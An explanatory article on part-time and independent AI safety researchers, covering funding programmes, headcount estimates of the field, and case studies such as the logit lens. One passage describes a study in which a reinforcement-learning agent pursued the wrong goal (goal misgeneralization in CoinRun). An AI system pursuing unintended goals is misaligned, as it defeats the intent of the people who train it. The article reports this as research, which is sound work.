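# Part-time and independent contributors to AI safety research

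## Who does AI safety research without a full-time salary

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. Much of the field is called alignment research, which the UK AI Security Institute describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as work on how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Some researchers run experiments on existing models, some try to prove theorems about systems that nobody has built yet, and others write about policy. These kinds of work require different resources. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, outsiders often struggle to do work that depends on the newest models and large amounts of computing, but the big companies have no particular advantage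 in many other kinds of inquiry. Someone with a laptop and free evenings can at least attempt the conceptual and theoretical work.

Full-time posts come from four kinds of employer. AI companies such as OpenAI employ safety researchers directly. Universities pay professors, postdoctoral researchers and some doctoral students. Governments also hire, and the UK AI Security Institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited over 100 technical staff. Nonprofits employ researchers with philanthropic money, sometimes in large sums. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a grant of $108 million outright plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but will not match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its change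 of name from Open Philanthropy.

A full-time funded researcher draws a salary, a stipend or a long grant to do AI safety research as a main job. Many people do this research under other arrangements. A part-time contributor spends a fraction of the working week on it, with or without pay. An independent researcher works outside any employing organisation, for example all week on a grant or for a few hours on Sundays. A person can be part-time, independent or both.

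### Four different situations

Some contributors earn a living at something else and do research in their spare time. John Wentworth, who works on alignment and the theory of agency (roughly, what it takes for a system to pursue goals), started this way. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he recalls researching agency problems and writing a fair amount on the forum LessWrong while working as a data scientist. Spare-time work can also be paid. In a comment on Schukraft (2022), *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a forum user called porby mentioned having a grant to do AI safety work part time, alongside business unrelated to AI.

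Academics who work on AI safety part-time are in a very different position from other part-time contributors, because they have a salary whatever happens to the project, as well as colleagues, students and an office that handles grants. The UK AI Security Institute has funded a project by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economics professors at Yale and MIT, and their colleagues to apply mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems. It has also funded a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict. Wentworth thought academics were freer than most people to shift most of their research to alignment without leaving their jobs. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the week any of these academics spends on it.

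People between jobs are the hardest to classify. Wentworth quit his job in late 2018, tried several things over the following year and got his first grant in late 2019. Someone in that position may work full weeks and earn nothing, so neither "full-time funded researcher" nor "part-time researcher" describes them well. This unpaid period is hard to skip because newcomers usually have to produce some work before anyone pays them for it. Drawing on a conversation with a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to individuals, Wentworth listed three ways to win a grant: an application that shows a grasp of the problem, a reference from someone the managers trust, or online writing that shows the same grasp. He expected most newcomers to need the writing. Four years later, a would-be applicant asked the UK AI Security Institute whether career changers with little research experience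 could apply to its alignment fund. The institute replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field.

Some independent researchers live on grants. Wentworth was one of them when he wrote his guide in 2021. He expected to make about $90,000 that year, set his own research agenda, spent about a day on each grant application and usually had an answer within a month. Newcomers may not get the same terms now, but individuals can still apply for grants. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, for example, is open to individuals, teams and organisations, with quarterly deadlines and decisions promised within about eight weeks of each. People on such grants may well work as many hours as company employees. By the definition above, they are full-time funded researchers without an employer, and it makes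 little sense to class them with hobbyists.

One person can move through several of these situations quickly. Within roughly a year, Wentworth went from contributing in his spare time to being between jobs to working on a grant. He would have fallen into different categories in surveys taken in 2018 and 2020.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Wentworth uses "independent" in "independent research" to mean self-employed. Nobody tells the researcher what to work on, and nobody pays them unless they arrange it. He also allows a broader sense, in which the researcher sets their own direction instead of joining someone else's agenda.

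Recent funding announcements mostly use "independent" to mean research done outside the AI companies. On 19 February 2026 (the date given by Business Today), OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute had set up the year before. OpenAI called it a fund for "independent alignment research" and contrasted such research with the work done inside frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. This usage goes back to at least 2023, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started a fund for safety research. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* promised support for "independent researchers from around the world affiliated with academic institutions", among others. A tenured professor with a laboratory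 and a dozen students is independent in this sense, but plainly not in Wentworth's. Independent research in this sense can also be funded by the AI companies. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the four founding companies are among the backers of that fund, which stands at over $10 million.

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship to support "independent safety and alignment research" by external researchers. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors. OpenAI expects fellows to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. The fellows are outsiders in that they have no access to the company's internal systems, but OpenAI pays and advises them for nearly five months, which stretches the meaning of "independent". If they work on it full time, they are full-time funded researchers while the stipend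 lasts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* for the Alignment Project invited applications from researchers at "any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide". In its answers to applicants' questions, the Institute was stricter, requiring applicants to have an employment contract with an organisation for as long as the funding ran. Doctoral students, who typically have no such contract, could collaborate on a project but not lead one. Yet in response to a question about teams of one or two people, the Institute said that independent researchers with a good idea could apply. It would usually pair them with a sponsoring organisation, which would receive and manage the money.

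So an individual without an employer could win a grant from the fund but ordinarily could not hold it. Other terms would also have been awkward for someone working alone. The smallest grant was £50,000, and the Institute normally paid monthly in arrears, against reports on agreed milestones, which is easier for a university with reserves than for a person who needs the money for living expenses.

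The fund is large for the field, at over £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 a project. It highlighted three of the winners to show the range of projects: the two university projects described above, and one from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. None of the three is by someone working outside an organisation. The other 57 may include such people, but "£27 million for independent research" does not mean £27 million for them. The Institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it had earlier promised a new round for the summer.

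Some support is more useful to people who already have an income. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people with safety projects on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Because the credits cover experiments but not living costs, they suit a salaried engineer with free weekends, or an academic, better than someone who has just quit their job.

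### Oblinger's suspicion

An early forum comment clearly sets out the question of how much people without full-time funding could add, and at what price. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a competition for essays that challenged its assumptions about AI. The competition ended when FTX collapsed that November. Schukraft, who worked at Open Philanthropy, then announced that his organisation would run a similar contest, partly so that people who had begun essays for the old one would not have wasted their effort. Open Philanthropy (2023) opened it the following March, with $225,000 for six winning entries. According to Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, it drew 135 submissions.

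Dan Oblinger replied to the first announcement on 2 December 2022. His LessWrong profile says that he has a PhD in AI, was a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and founded several robotics, AI and computer-vision companies. He wrote that he suspected that for every researcher with full-time funding for AI safety, there were ten qualified people with interest and novel ideas who would probably never get it. He thought prizes could let this larger group take part "in a very capital efficient way", but that their contributions would probably take longer to unfold and would ideally involve a good deal of feedback from the full-time researchers. The comment had a score of 2 on the surviving copy of the thread, against 291 for the announcement, which suggests it had little influence.

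Oblinger presented the ten-to-one ratio as a guess. He cited no survey or count, and he did not define "qualified". The ratio could change a lot depending on whether he meant qualified to write a useful essay or qualified to run a research programme, which is a much higher bar. His ten also include people who could contribute but don't. A headcount of funded researchers would therefore establish only one side of the ratio, because willing outsiders do not appear on staff lists.

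Even a correct ratio of people would be a poor measure of the amount of work. Work is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time or the same amount of time split among part-time workers. If each of Oblinger's ten gives four hours a week, together they supply forty hours, or about one FTE, and the hidden community works as many hours as the funded one. They would supply a quarter as much at one hour each and two and a half times as much at ten. Equal hours also don't guarantee equal results, because a person who returns to a problem every Saturday loses some of the morning to remembering where they were.

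A grant is money that a funder commits before the work is done, usually with conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, distinguishes its grants from both unrestricted gifts and contracts, and attaches reporting requirements, deliverables and a payment schedule. A small grant goes to an individual and ranges from a few hundred dollars to about a year's living costs. A prize is money that a funder pays after the work is done, for entries that judges rank best or that meet a stated test. Capital efficiency is the amount of useful research a funder gets per dollar spent, including the cost of choosing and judging. For example, awarding six prizes worth $225,000 in total costs more than that if highly paid people must read 135 essays to pick the winners.

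The money also has to produce research that would not have happened without it. Earlier in the same thread, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that contests of this kind bring in much more good work, particularly after subtracting what the entrants would have done anyway. Porby, also in the thread, reported that the week spent on an entry for the earlier competition had come entirely out of time for non-AI business, and that the essay would almost certainly not have existed without a financial incentive. Porby's report directly counters that doubt, but it covers only one entrant and one essay.

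Oblinger's request for feedback complicates his claim about cost. He wanted the full-time community to give outside researchers informed criticism early enough to change their work. By his own ratio, there are ten outsiders for each full-time researcher. Spending an hour a week on each outsider would take ten hours, a quarter of a full-time researcher's forty-hour week. The prize money might still be well spent, but the total cost would also include this salaried time.

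## How many people contribute, and what the counts leave out

Several people have estimated how many researchers have full-time funding for AI safety, which is one side of the ten-to-one ratio that Oblinger guessed. Data on the other side is fragmentary and comes mostly from efforts to count something else.

### Counting staff

Forum discussions of the field's size usually start from Stephen McAleese's figures. In September 2022 he listed the organisations he could find that worked on AI safety, by which he meant work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). He guessed how many researchers each had, using staff pages, conversations with employees, publication lists and LinkedIn. His central guesses were 277 technical researchers and 86 people working on governance and other non-technical questions, which he rounded up to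 a total of 400. His range for the total was 140 to 761.

The largest entry in the technical table was a row called "Other", with 80 people. To count them, McAleese looked up everyone who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical alignment work, and removed those whose employers were already on his list. The remaining people included independent researchers such as Wentworth, master's and doctoral students, and people in training programmes. So more than a quarter of the technical researchers he counted worked outside the listed organisations, but the table doesn't show how many of them were independent.

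In September 2025 he repeated the exercise with longer lists and got about 1,100 FTEs. He estimated 620 at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 other organisations, and rounded these to 600 and 500. The new tables have no "Other" row. They list Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy individually but have no row for other people who work alone, so another independent researcher could have worked full time on a grant throughout 2025 without being counted.

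The missing "Other" row also makes the growth hard to measure. Without it, the technical count for 2022 falls to 197, so the count at listed organisations appears to have tripled in three years. Some of that growth comes from a more complete list, because the 2025 version includes groups that already existed in 2022 but that McAleese had missed or left out. One is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, founded in 2018, which he counted as 20 FTEs.

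Readers found other problems. McAleese had listed Apart Research, which runs weekend research competitions, in two rows, one with 10 FTEs and the other with 40. One reader asked whether he meant to separate the core team from the volunteers, but he replied that it was a mistake. The duplicate inflated the total by at most 40 FTEs. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 in the table. An employee of a Cambridge centre listed at 25 FTEs thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

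The Berkeley researcher's more serious criticism was that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organisations, while a lot of safety work happens in places that don't describe themselves that way, particularly universities. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a researcher who divides their time between ordinary work on language models and new alignment methods. This person, who works full-time but only partly on safety, would not appear in his count.

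*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) reached almost the same total as McAleese's first count. Hilton, who worked for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were 400 FTEs in December 2022, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. He left out people still training for the work and counted only time spent directly on existential risk. He thought that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles such as support, but he was highly uncertain about this.

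Hilton got to 400 by combining three estimates. A public database called AI Watch gave him an average of 196 technical FTEs. An earlier model that included academics gave 580, and McAleese's list, with small changes, gave 267. He took their geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together:

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

The same calculation for governance and strategy gives about 107, for a total of roughly 420. Because Hilton's estimate uses McAleese's list, the agreement between their totals is weaker confirmation than it looks, although leaving the list out raises Hilton's total only to about 460. The gap between 196 and 580 is more worrying, since both figures are meant to describe the same technical workforce in the same year. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and doubted that more time would change it enough to affect anyone's decisions. That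 seems fair for his purpose, which was to show that few people worked on the problem, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the number in a ratio.

A 2026 count covers safety staff at four AI companies, but there is apparently no new count of the whole field. Olson (2026) published the company count in March, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, after the companies declined to give her figures. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for her. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which carries the same column, the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said this was too low but would not supply a better number.

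McAleese's 2025 tables list 105 FTEs at those companies, with no entry for xAI. Glass.ai used a wider definition that covered security and harm to users' mental health, and it also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who report flaws for a bounty. Some of its "full-time" staff may therefore be outsiders who do occasional work. Replacing the 105 with Glass.ai's figure would raise McAleese's total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. That mixes two definitions, but it gives some idea of how much a single line of the table can change the total.

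### Counts that include part-timers

The only count that separates part-timers from the rest comes from a forum comment posted in September 2018. The commenter reported counting 37 researchers with a safety focus, not including those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They also counted 38 people who did safety work "at various levels of part-time". Most of the researchers had at least a PhD and were concerned with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

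That gives a ratio of about one to one, or a little less once MIRI's staff are added to the full-time side. The commenter offered to email the spreadsheet and mentioned a copy in an 80,000 Hours discussion group, but named nobody in the comment, so readers can't tell from it whether the 38 were professors with other interests or people working in the evenings. A count of people with doctorates would also miss most hobbyists. Still, having a PhD is one reasonable reading of "qualified", and by that standard the commenter found far fewer than ten part-timers for each full-time researcher. The count doesn't show how many others would have contributed if offered money.

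Two years later Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, collected several overlapping lists in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 and knew that 37 were full-time (the match with the 2018 figure seems to be a coincidence). The other 57 outnumber them by about 1.5 to one, although some may have been full-time without his knowing. Leech also wrote that the part of the field connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, had "a lot of hobbyists", but he did not say how many.

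His main subject was a much larger group: academics whose ordinary work happens to help with safety. He started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied it by the share of their work that might be relevant. In his notation that share is

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and CS is the part of that work that overlaps with short-term safety. S is the share that is already short-term safety work, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term. If, for illustration, C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 5% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is (C × CS + S) × SL, or 0.95%. That is about 800 of 84,000 people, twice McAleese and Hilton's 2022 count of the whole field, and the estimate would double if SL were 20%.

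Leech then assumed that each unit of this neighbouring work was 80% less effective than deliberate work on advanced AI, which would cut 800 to 160. He warned readers not to trust his model's averages. Commenters mostly thought he had still been too generous. One argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will seldom solve its core problems. Disagreement over this objection is the main reason estimates of the field differ so widely. If it is right, the universities' ordinary output can largely be ignored; otherwise, the staff lists leave out a large part of the work. Hilton adapted his figure of 580 from an estimate of Leech's.

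### Authors with one paper

Publications offer another way to find people who are not listed on a safety organisation's staff page. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model judge whether each match belonged in the set. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 4,564 of those authors (22%) had two or more papers in the set.

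The authors divide as follows. Someone counts as "safety only" if all the keyword matches in their papers came from the safety list.

| Authors | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| With two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |
| With one paper | 8,401 | 6,261 | 1,464 | 16,126 |

Paper counts don't reliably identify part-time contributors. Some of the 8,401 people with a single safety paper surely work part-time, but the group can also include a doctoral student on a full stipend who published a first paper in 2025, or a company researcher whose other work stays inside the company. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the biggest conferences, so a productive full-time researcher could easily appear only once. Conversely, a professor who spends one afternoon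 a week on safety may have a dozen papers, because students do most of the work on them.

One-paper authors are also common in every field, including those where nearly everyone has a salary. Under Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about publishing, the number of authors with *x* papers falls roughly as 1/*x*². If that held exactly, 61% of authors would have one paper. The 78% here is higher, but rapid growth would raise it because newcomers have had little time to publish again. NeurIPS alone grew from 9,617 distinct authors in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

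The data show that many more people have contributed to at least one safety paper than work at safety organisations. They contain very little information about who paid for the work or how long it took, because Roytburg and Miller were studying how seldom safety and ethics researchers work together and had no reason to ask about anyone's employment. They dropped authors with only one paper from their network of collaborators because including them made it too sparse. Their data also leave out people who publish only on forums.

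### Working through ten to one

Ten outsiders for each of McAleese's 600 technical FTEs would be 6,000 people. If each gave five hours of a 40-hour week, they would supply 6,000 × 5 / 40 = 750 FTEs, more than the funded technical field. Oblinger's claim would then be important, because funders would be overlooking more than half of the available labour.

The result depends on the hours and on how many of the 6,000 are qualified and willing to take part. The table gives the FTEs for other values.

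| Hours a week each | All 6,000 contribute | Half contribute | One in ten contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 75 | 15 |
| 2 | 300 | 150 | 30 |
| 5 | 750 | 375 | 75 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 750 | 150 |

Ten outsiders match one full-time researcher if each works four hours a week. If only half of them contribute, each contributor has to work eight hours. If only one in ten does, those 600 people would each have to work 40 hours, which would make them full-time researchers.

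The 600 is also uncertain. If McAleese missed half of the technical workforce, the true figure is 1,200, and the same 6,000 outsiders outnumber it five to one. One of his readers suspected an undercount of 50 to 100%, because his figures for past years had risen from one edition to the next. Part of that rise came from a change in his model, so this is weak evidence, but everything that Glass.ai and the Berkeley researcher found also suggests an undercount. A larger funded field would make the outsiders less important, unless their number has been underestimated too.

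MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026). That is 3.7 people for each of McAleese's 600 technical FTEs, from one round of one programme. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an unsuccessful applicant to an earlier round reported spending 22 hours on the application, including a coding assessment and a work test. So 2,200, minus any applicants who already had funding in the field, is a reasonable lower bound on the number of people with a serious interest.

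The number of applicants is a poor guide to how many people are qualified. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the programme places about 120 fellows per cohort. If everyone who applied could do useful research, the pool holds 3.7 qualified people per technical FTE. If only those who got a place could, it holds 0.2. The true figure is presumably in between, because MATS has a limited number of mentors and must turn away some capable people. Adding up the applicants to different programmes would not help, since the same people apply to several. For example, yeedrag recommended polishing the MATS application and then copying most of it into the others. Some people also reapply to MATS in later rounds.

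MATS applicants may not be the people Oblinger had in mind, either. The fellowship is paid and in person, so an engineer who has some ideas about alignment but also a mortgage to pay has little reason to apply. The Open Philanthropy essay contest asked for much less commitment and drew 135 submissions in 2023, when the field had perhaps 400 FTEs. Even if every entrant was an outsider, that would be about one outsider for every three funded researchers. This counts only people who responded to one contest on a narrow set of questions, so it is a low floor.

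The conference data point the other way. There are 16 authors with safety-only papers for each of McAleese's 600 technical FTEs, and peer reviewers have accepted at least one paper from each author. On this definition of "qualified", Oblinger's ten to one looks too cautious. But the count of authors covers six years, includes some of the funded researchers, and probably includes many people with salaries for other research. If each of the 8,401 people with one paper spent three months on it, they supplied about 2,100 years of work over the period, or an average of 350 FTEs. Nobody has measured how long they actually spent, and halving the three months would halve the result.

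A ratio of ten to one is therefore believable for people who already do research for a living and could turn some of it towards safety. There is much less support for it among unpaid enthusiasts with the skill to contribute. The small counts from 2018 and 2020 found between one and two part-timers for each full-time researcher, and those included academics. The field has changed so much since then that the old ratios may now be far too high or far too low.

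### A survey that could settle it

Researchers could get a better count from a survey at modest cost. They would combine lists of conference authors, forum posters, applicants to programmes and grant funds, and staff of safety organisations, then remove duplicates. They would ask a random sample of these people how many hours they had spent on AI safety research in the past month, who had paid for those hours, and what their main job was. They would also ask how many more hours people would work if they had a grant, and what they would give up to do so. The answers would make it possible to count contributors in full-time equivalents and to distinguish salaried academics from people between jobs, which none of the existing estimates can do.

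The overlap between lists would help to estimate how many people are on none of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some and seeing how many of them turn up in the next catch. Suppose one list had 900 forum posters and another had 2,000 programme applicants, with 300 people on both. A third of the posters would then be applicants. If applicants were also a third of the whole community, the community would number 6,000. But people who post are probably more likely than others to apply, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. People who neither post nor apply to anything would still be hard to count.

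Whether respondents are qualified would need a separate test, because people are unreliable judges of their own ability. Experienced researchers could grade short samples of work from funded and unfunded respondents without knowing who was funded. They would need at least two standards, one for essays and one for research programmes. For experimental research, something like the coding assessment and three-hour work test that yeedrag took for MATS might be enough. A suitable test is less obvious for conceptual work, where experienced researchers often disagree about whether a finished piece is any good.

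## What they have produced compared with full-time researchers

Many people in AI safety believe that most researchers do worse work alone than they would in a university group, nonprofit or company. Defenders of independent work answer that much of the best research has come from independents and very small groups. They concede that many independents never produce anything useful, and that organisations get steadier results from the people they hire. But they think a lot of those results do more harm than good, because employees who get stuck on a hard safety problem tend to drift into "capabilities work", ordinary machine-learning engineering that makes AI systems more capable without making them safer.

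*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post about jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, takes this worry furthest. It argues, among other things, that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help a company turn them into products, and that research on a dangerous capability can inspire other people to build it. If this were right, cutting the companies' safety budgets would apparently benefit the world, which is hard to believe. If that conclusion is wrong, at least some of the companies' safety research is useful, and the case for independents has to rest on the quality of their own work.

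The two sides disagree partly because one is describing the typical researcher and the other the best work, so both could be right. The defenders also tend to count groups of three or four people, such as Redwood Research in its early days, as independent. People in such groups usually draw salaries, so their successes may show that small teams work well but are not evidence about people who do research in the evenings.

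### Who was paid, and when

The logit lens is probably the best candidate for an important result from someone's spare time. A language model such as GPT-2 passes text through a stack of layers and makes its prediction of the next word from the output of the last one. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried reading a prediction off every layer. In the largest version of GPT-2, each layer produces a list of 1,600 numbers, *h*. A matrix *W* with 50,257 rows, one for each word or piece of a word in the vocabulary, converts the final list into a score for each possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the output of any earlier layer *k*, after rescaling it:

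p(k) = softmax(W × h(k))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The intermediate predictions mostly made sense. Early layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind, but by the middle of the network the prediction was often good, and later layers refined it. The method takes very little code and gives a partial view of what a model is doing at each step.

Many other researchers picked up the logit lens. A course page from Bau Lab, a university group that studies the insides of neural networks, calls it the first attempt to interpret the internal workings of a GPT-like model and credits "an anonymous blog post". A refined version, the tuned lens, gives readable predictions in early layers where the original fails, and forum posts were still linking to the original in July 2026. The work was influential and published outside the usual channels, but it may not have been unpaid,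 since nostalgebraist introduced the idea as an observation from "my work with GPT-2", which could describe a hobby or a job.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent was still good at the game but was pursuing the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. These were the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a broader paper on how alignment could go wrong, draws on them when discussing it.

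The authors met through the AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. The camp and Open Philanthropy both helped fund the work, and one author, Lee Sharkey, also had support from the Long-Term Future Fund and the German state's research foundation. Of the five original and later authors outside DeepMind, four gave a university affiliation and Jack Koch gave none. So most were not hobbyists, though some may have worked on this project only part-time.

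Two more experienced researchers joined late. David Krueger of Cambridge came in after the first preprint, proposed one of the experiments and a formal definition, and did much of the writing. Under that definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where τ is the path the agent takes. The left side is the probability of that path if something pursuing a goal produced it, and the right side is its probability if an arbitrary program did. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind tested the definition on a small grid. It gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to an agent heading for the wrong square, and 7% to one that had merely lost its way. The team admitted that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments. The coin experiment came from the original Camp group, so a part-time programme does deserve credit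 for the main finding, but the published version also depended on people with research jobs.

Some recent teams are similarly mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists five of its 24 authors as "Independent", alongside staff from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The label shows that the five had no institution to name, but not whether anyone paid them.

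Wentworth's case supports independent research better than it supports part-time research. He wrote about agency while he had a job, but by 2021 he had been living on grants for about two years. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* he advised newcomers to ease in alongside a job and go full time by their first grant at the latest. Steven Byrnes, one of the two individuals on McAleese's 2025 list, also had grant money as an independent. It came from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides how to spend it.

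None of these cases is a documented example of major research done unpaid alongside an unrelated job. They fit the sceptics' claim that nearly all important contributions have come from people with funding. But Wentworth wrote unpaid before he was funded, and counting only what people do after their first grant leaves out what that unpaid period contributed.

### Why a list of successes gives no average

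Suppose 600 funded researchers produce 60 notable results in a year, and people who work five hours a week produce 15. Part-timers would then account for one notable result in five, enough to make an impressive list. But whether they were more or less productive than the funded researchers would depend on how many part-timers there were.

| Part-timers | FTEs at five hours a week | Notable results | Results per FTE | Results per FTE among funded staff |
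|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 375 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The 15 successes are consistent with part-timers being less than half as productive as staff or slightly more productive. Nobody knows the number of part-timers to within a factor of three, so no list of cases can settle which is true. A list of failures would have the same problem and would be harder to compile, because people rarely announce that they have abandoned a project.

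Part-timers who do well often get a grant or a job and go full-time, which makes the remaining part-timers look worse as a group. Organisations also hire partly based on earlier work, so their employees might do better than outsiders even if working there didn't improve their research. It would be fairer to compare people who narrowly won a grant or a job with people who narrowly missed one, and to grade their later work without knowing which group it came from.

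Research output is hard to grade. Conference acceptance is the usual shortcut, but Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance can still be informative across hundreds of papers, but it is close to useless for comparing four or five case histories. It would also leave out the logit lens, which was published as a blog post.

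### What fits into a few hours a week

Theory requires no equipment, and Wentworth argued that it also suits outsiders because alignment lacks a paradigm, a shared view of what the main problems are and how to attack them. Someone outside an organisation has no existing agenda to defend and can bring in ideas from other fields. Wentworth himself drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and never went to graduate school. By this argument, an engineer or biologist with a day job could be more useful than another person with the standard background. He also warned that if an idea comes from programming experience and a little machine learning, someone has quite likely had it already, even if it seems new.

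The lack of a paradigm also disadvantages part-timers, because without shared assumptions researchers must read a lot of other people's work and explain their own approach at length. If this takes three hours a week regardless of total hours, someone working 40 hours has 37 left for new research, and someone working five has two. At five hours a week each, 6,000 outsiders would then have only 300 of their 750 FTEs left for new research, against 555 for McAleese's 600 funded technical researchers. The three-hour figure is a guess, but any fixed weekly overhead makes an hour of part-time work less productive than an hour of full-time work.

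Part-time and independent contributors can also run small experiments on public models. OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameters, so nostalgebraist could examine the model without permission, and shared the code in a notebook that anyone could run in a browser. A second notebook in 2021 extended the method to other models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The CoinRun team likewise modified an existing set of games. People can also contribute by suggesting experiments for others to run, which can take an afternoon. Two of the CoinRun team's other tests came from suggestions on the Alignment Forum. One trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the same corner of a maze, and the other rewarded an agent for opening chests but not for collecting keys.

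Criticism and replication suit part-timers for a similar reason, since each piece of work can stand alone. For example, two readers' forum comments corrected one of the more striking claims in the logit lens post, whose first version described the input as vanishing after a single layer. The evidence was the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between each layer's prediction and the final one. A reader called Gurkenglas pointed out that this evidence was incomplete. KL divergence generally changes when the two distributions are swapped. Gurkenglas and a second reader suggested measuring from the input as well, and on that measure the change after the first layer was far smaller.

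Almost no one without an employer can do large training runs. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, less than a decade ago a handful of GPUs could train a language model, and a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT. Companies now build the leading models in private and do more and more of the safety research themselves. Grants of computing credits don't let an outsider examine a model before its release.

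Long projects are also difficult because they take part-time researchers much longer to finish. A researcher who works only on Saturdays gets about 50 working days a year, so a project that takes a full-time researcher four months, or roughly 80 working days, would take more than a year and a half. By then the model under study may be obsolete, or somebody else may have published the result.

### Closed models

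Some people argue that secrecy at AI companies has made most outside safety research ineffective. OpenAI has stopped publishing important details of how it builds its models, and other groups also keep work private. An outsider might therefore spend a year on a problem that a company has already solved, or study a fault that newer models no longer have. Even a good result may have no effect if the company's engineers prefer methods they already know.

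Academics have a related complaint about studying models that they can only query through a company's interface. *Mo Putera's Shortform* quotes interviews in which the researcher Anna Rogers describes checking whether GPT-3 can complete some string of text as "product testing for free". Julian Michael recalls that people called such work "API science" and doubted that it was science at all. Methods like the logit lens can't be used through such an interface because they need the numbers inside the model.

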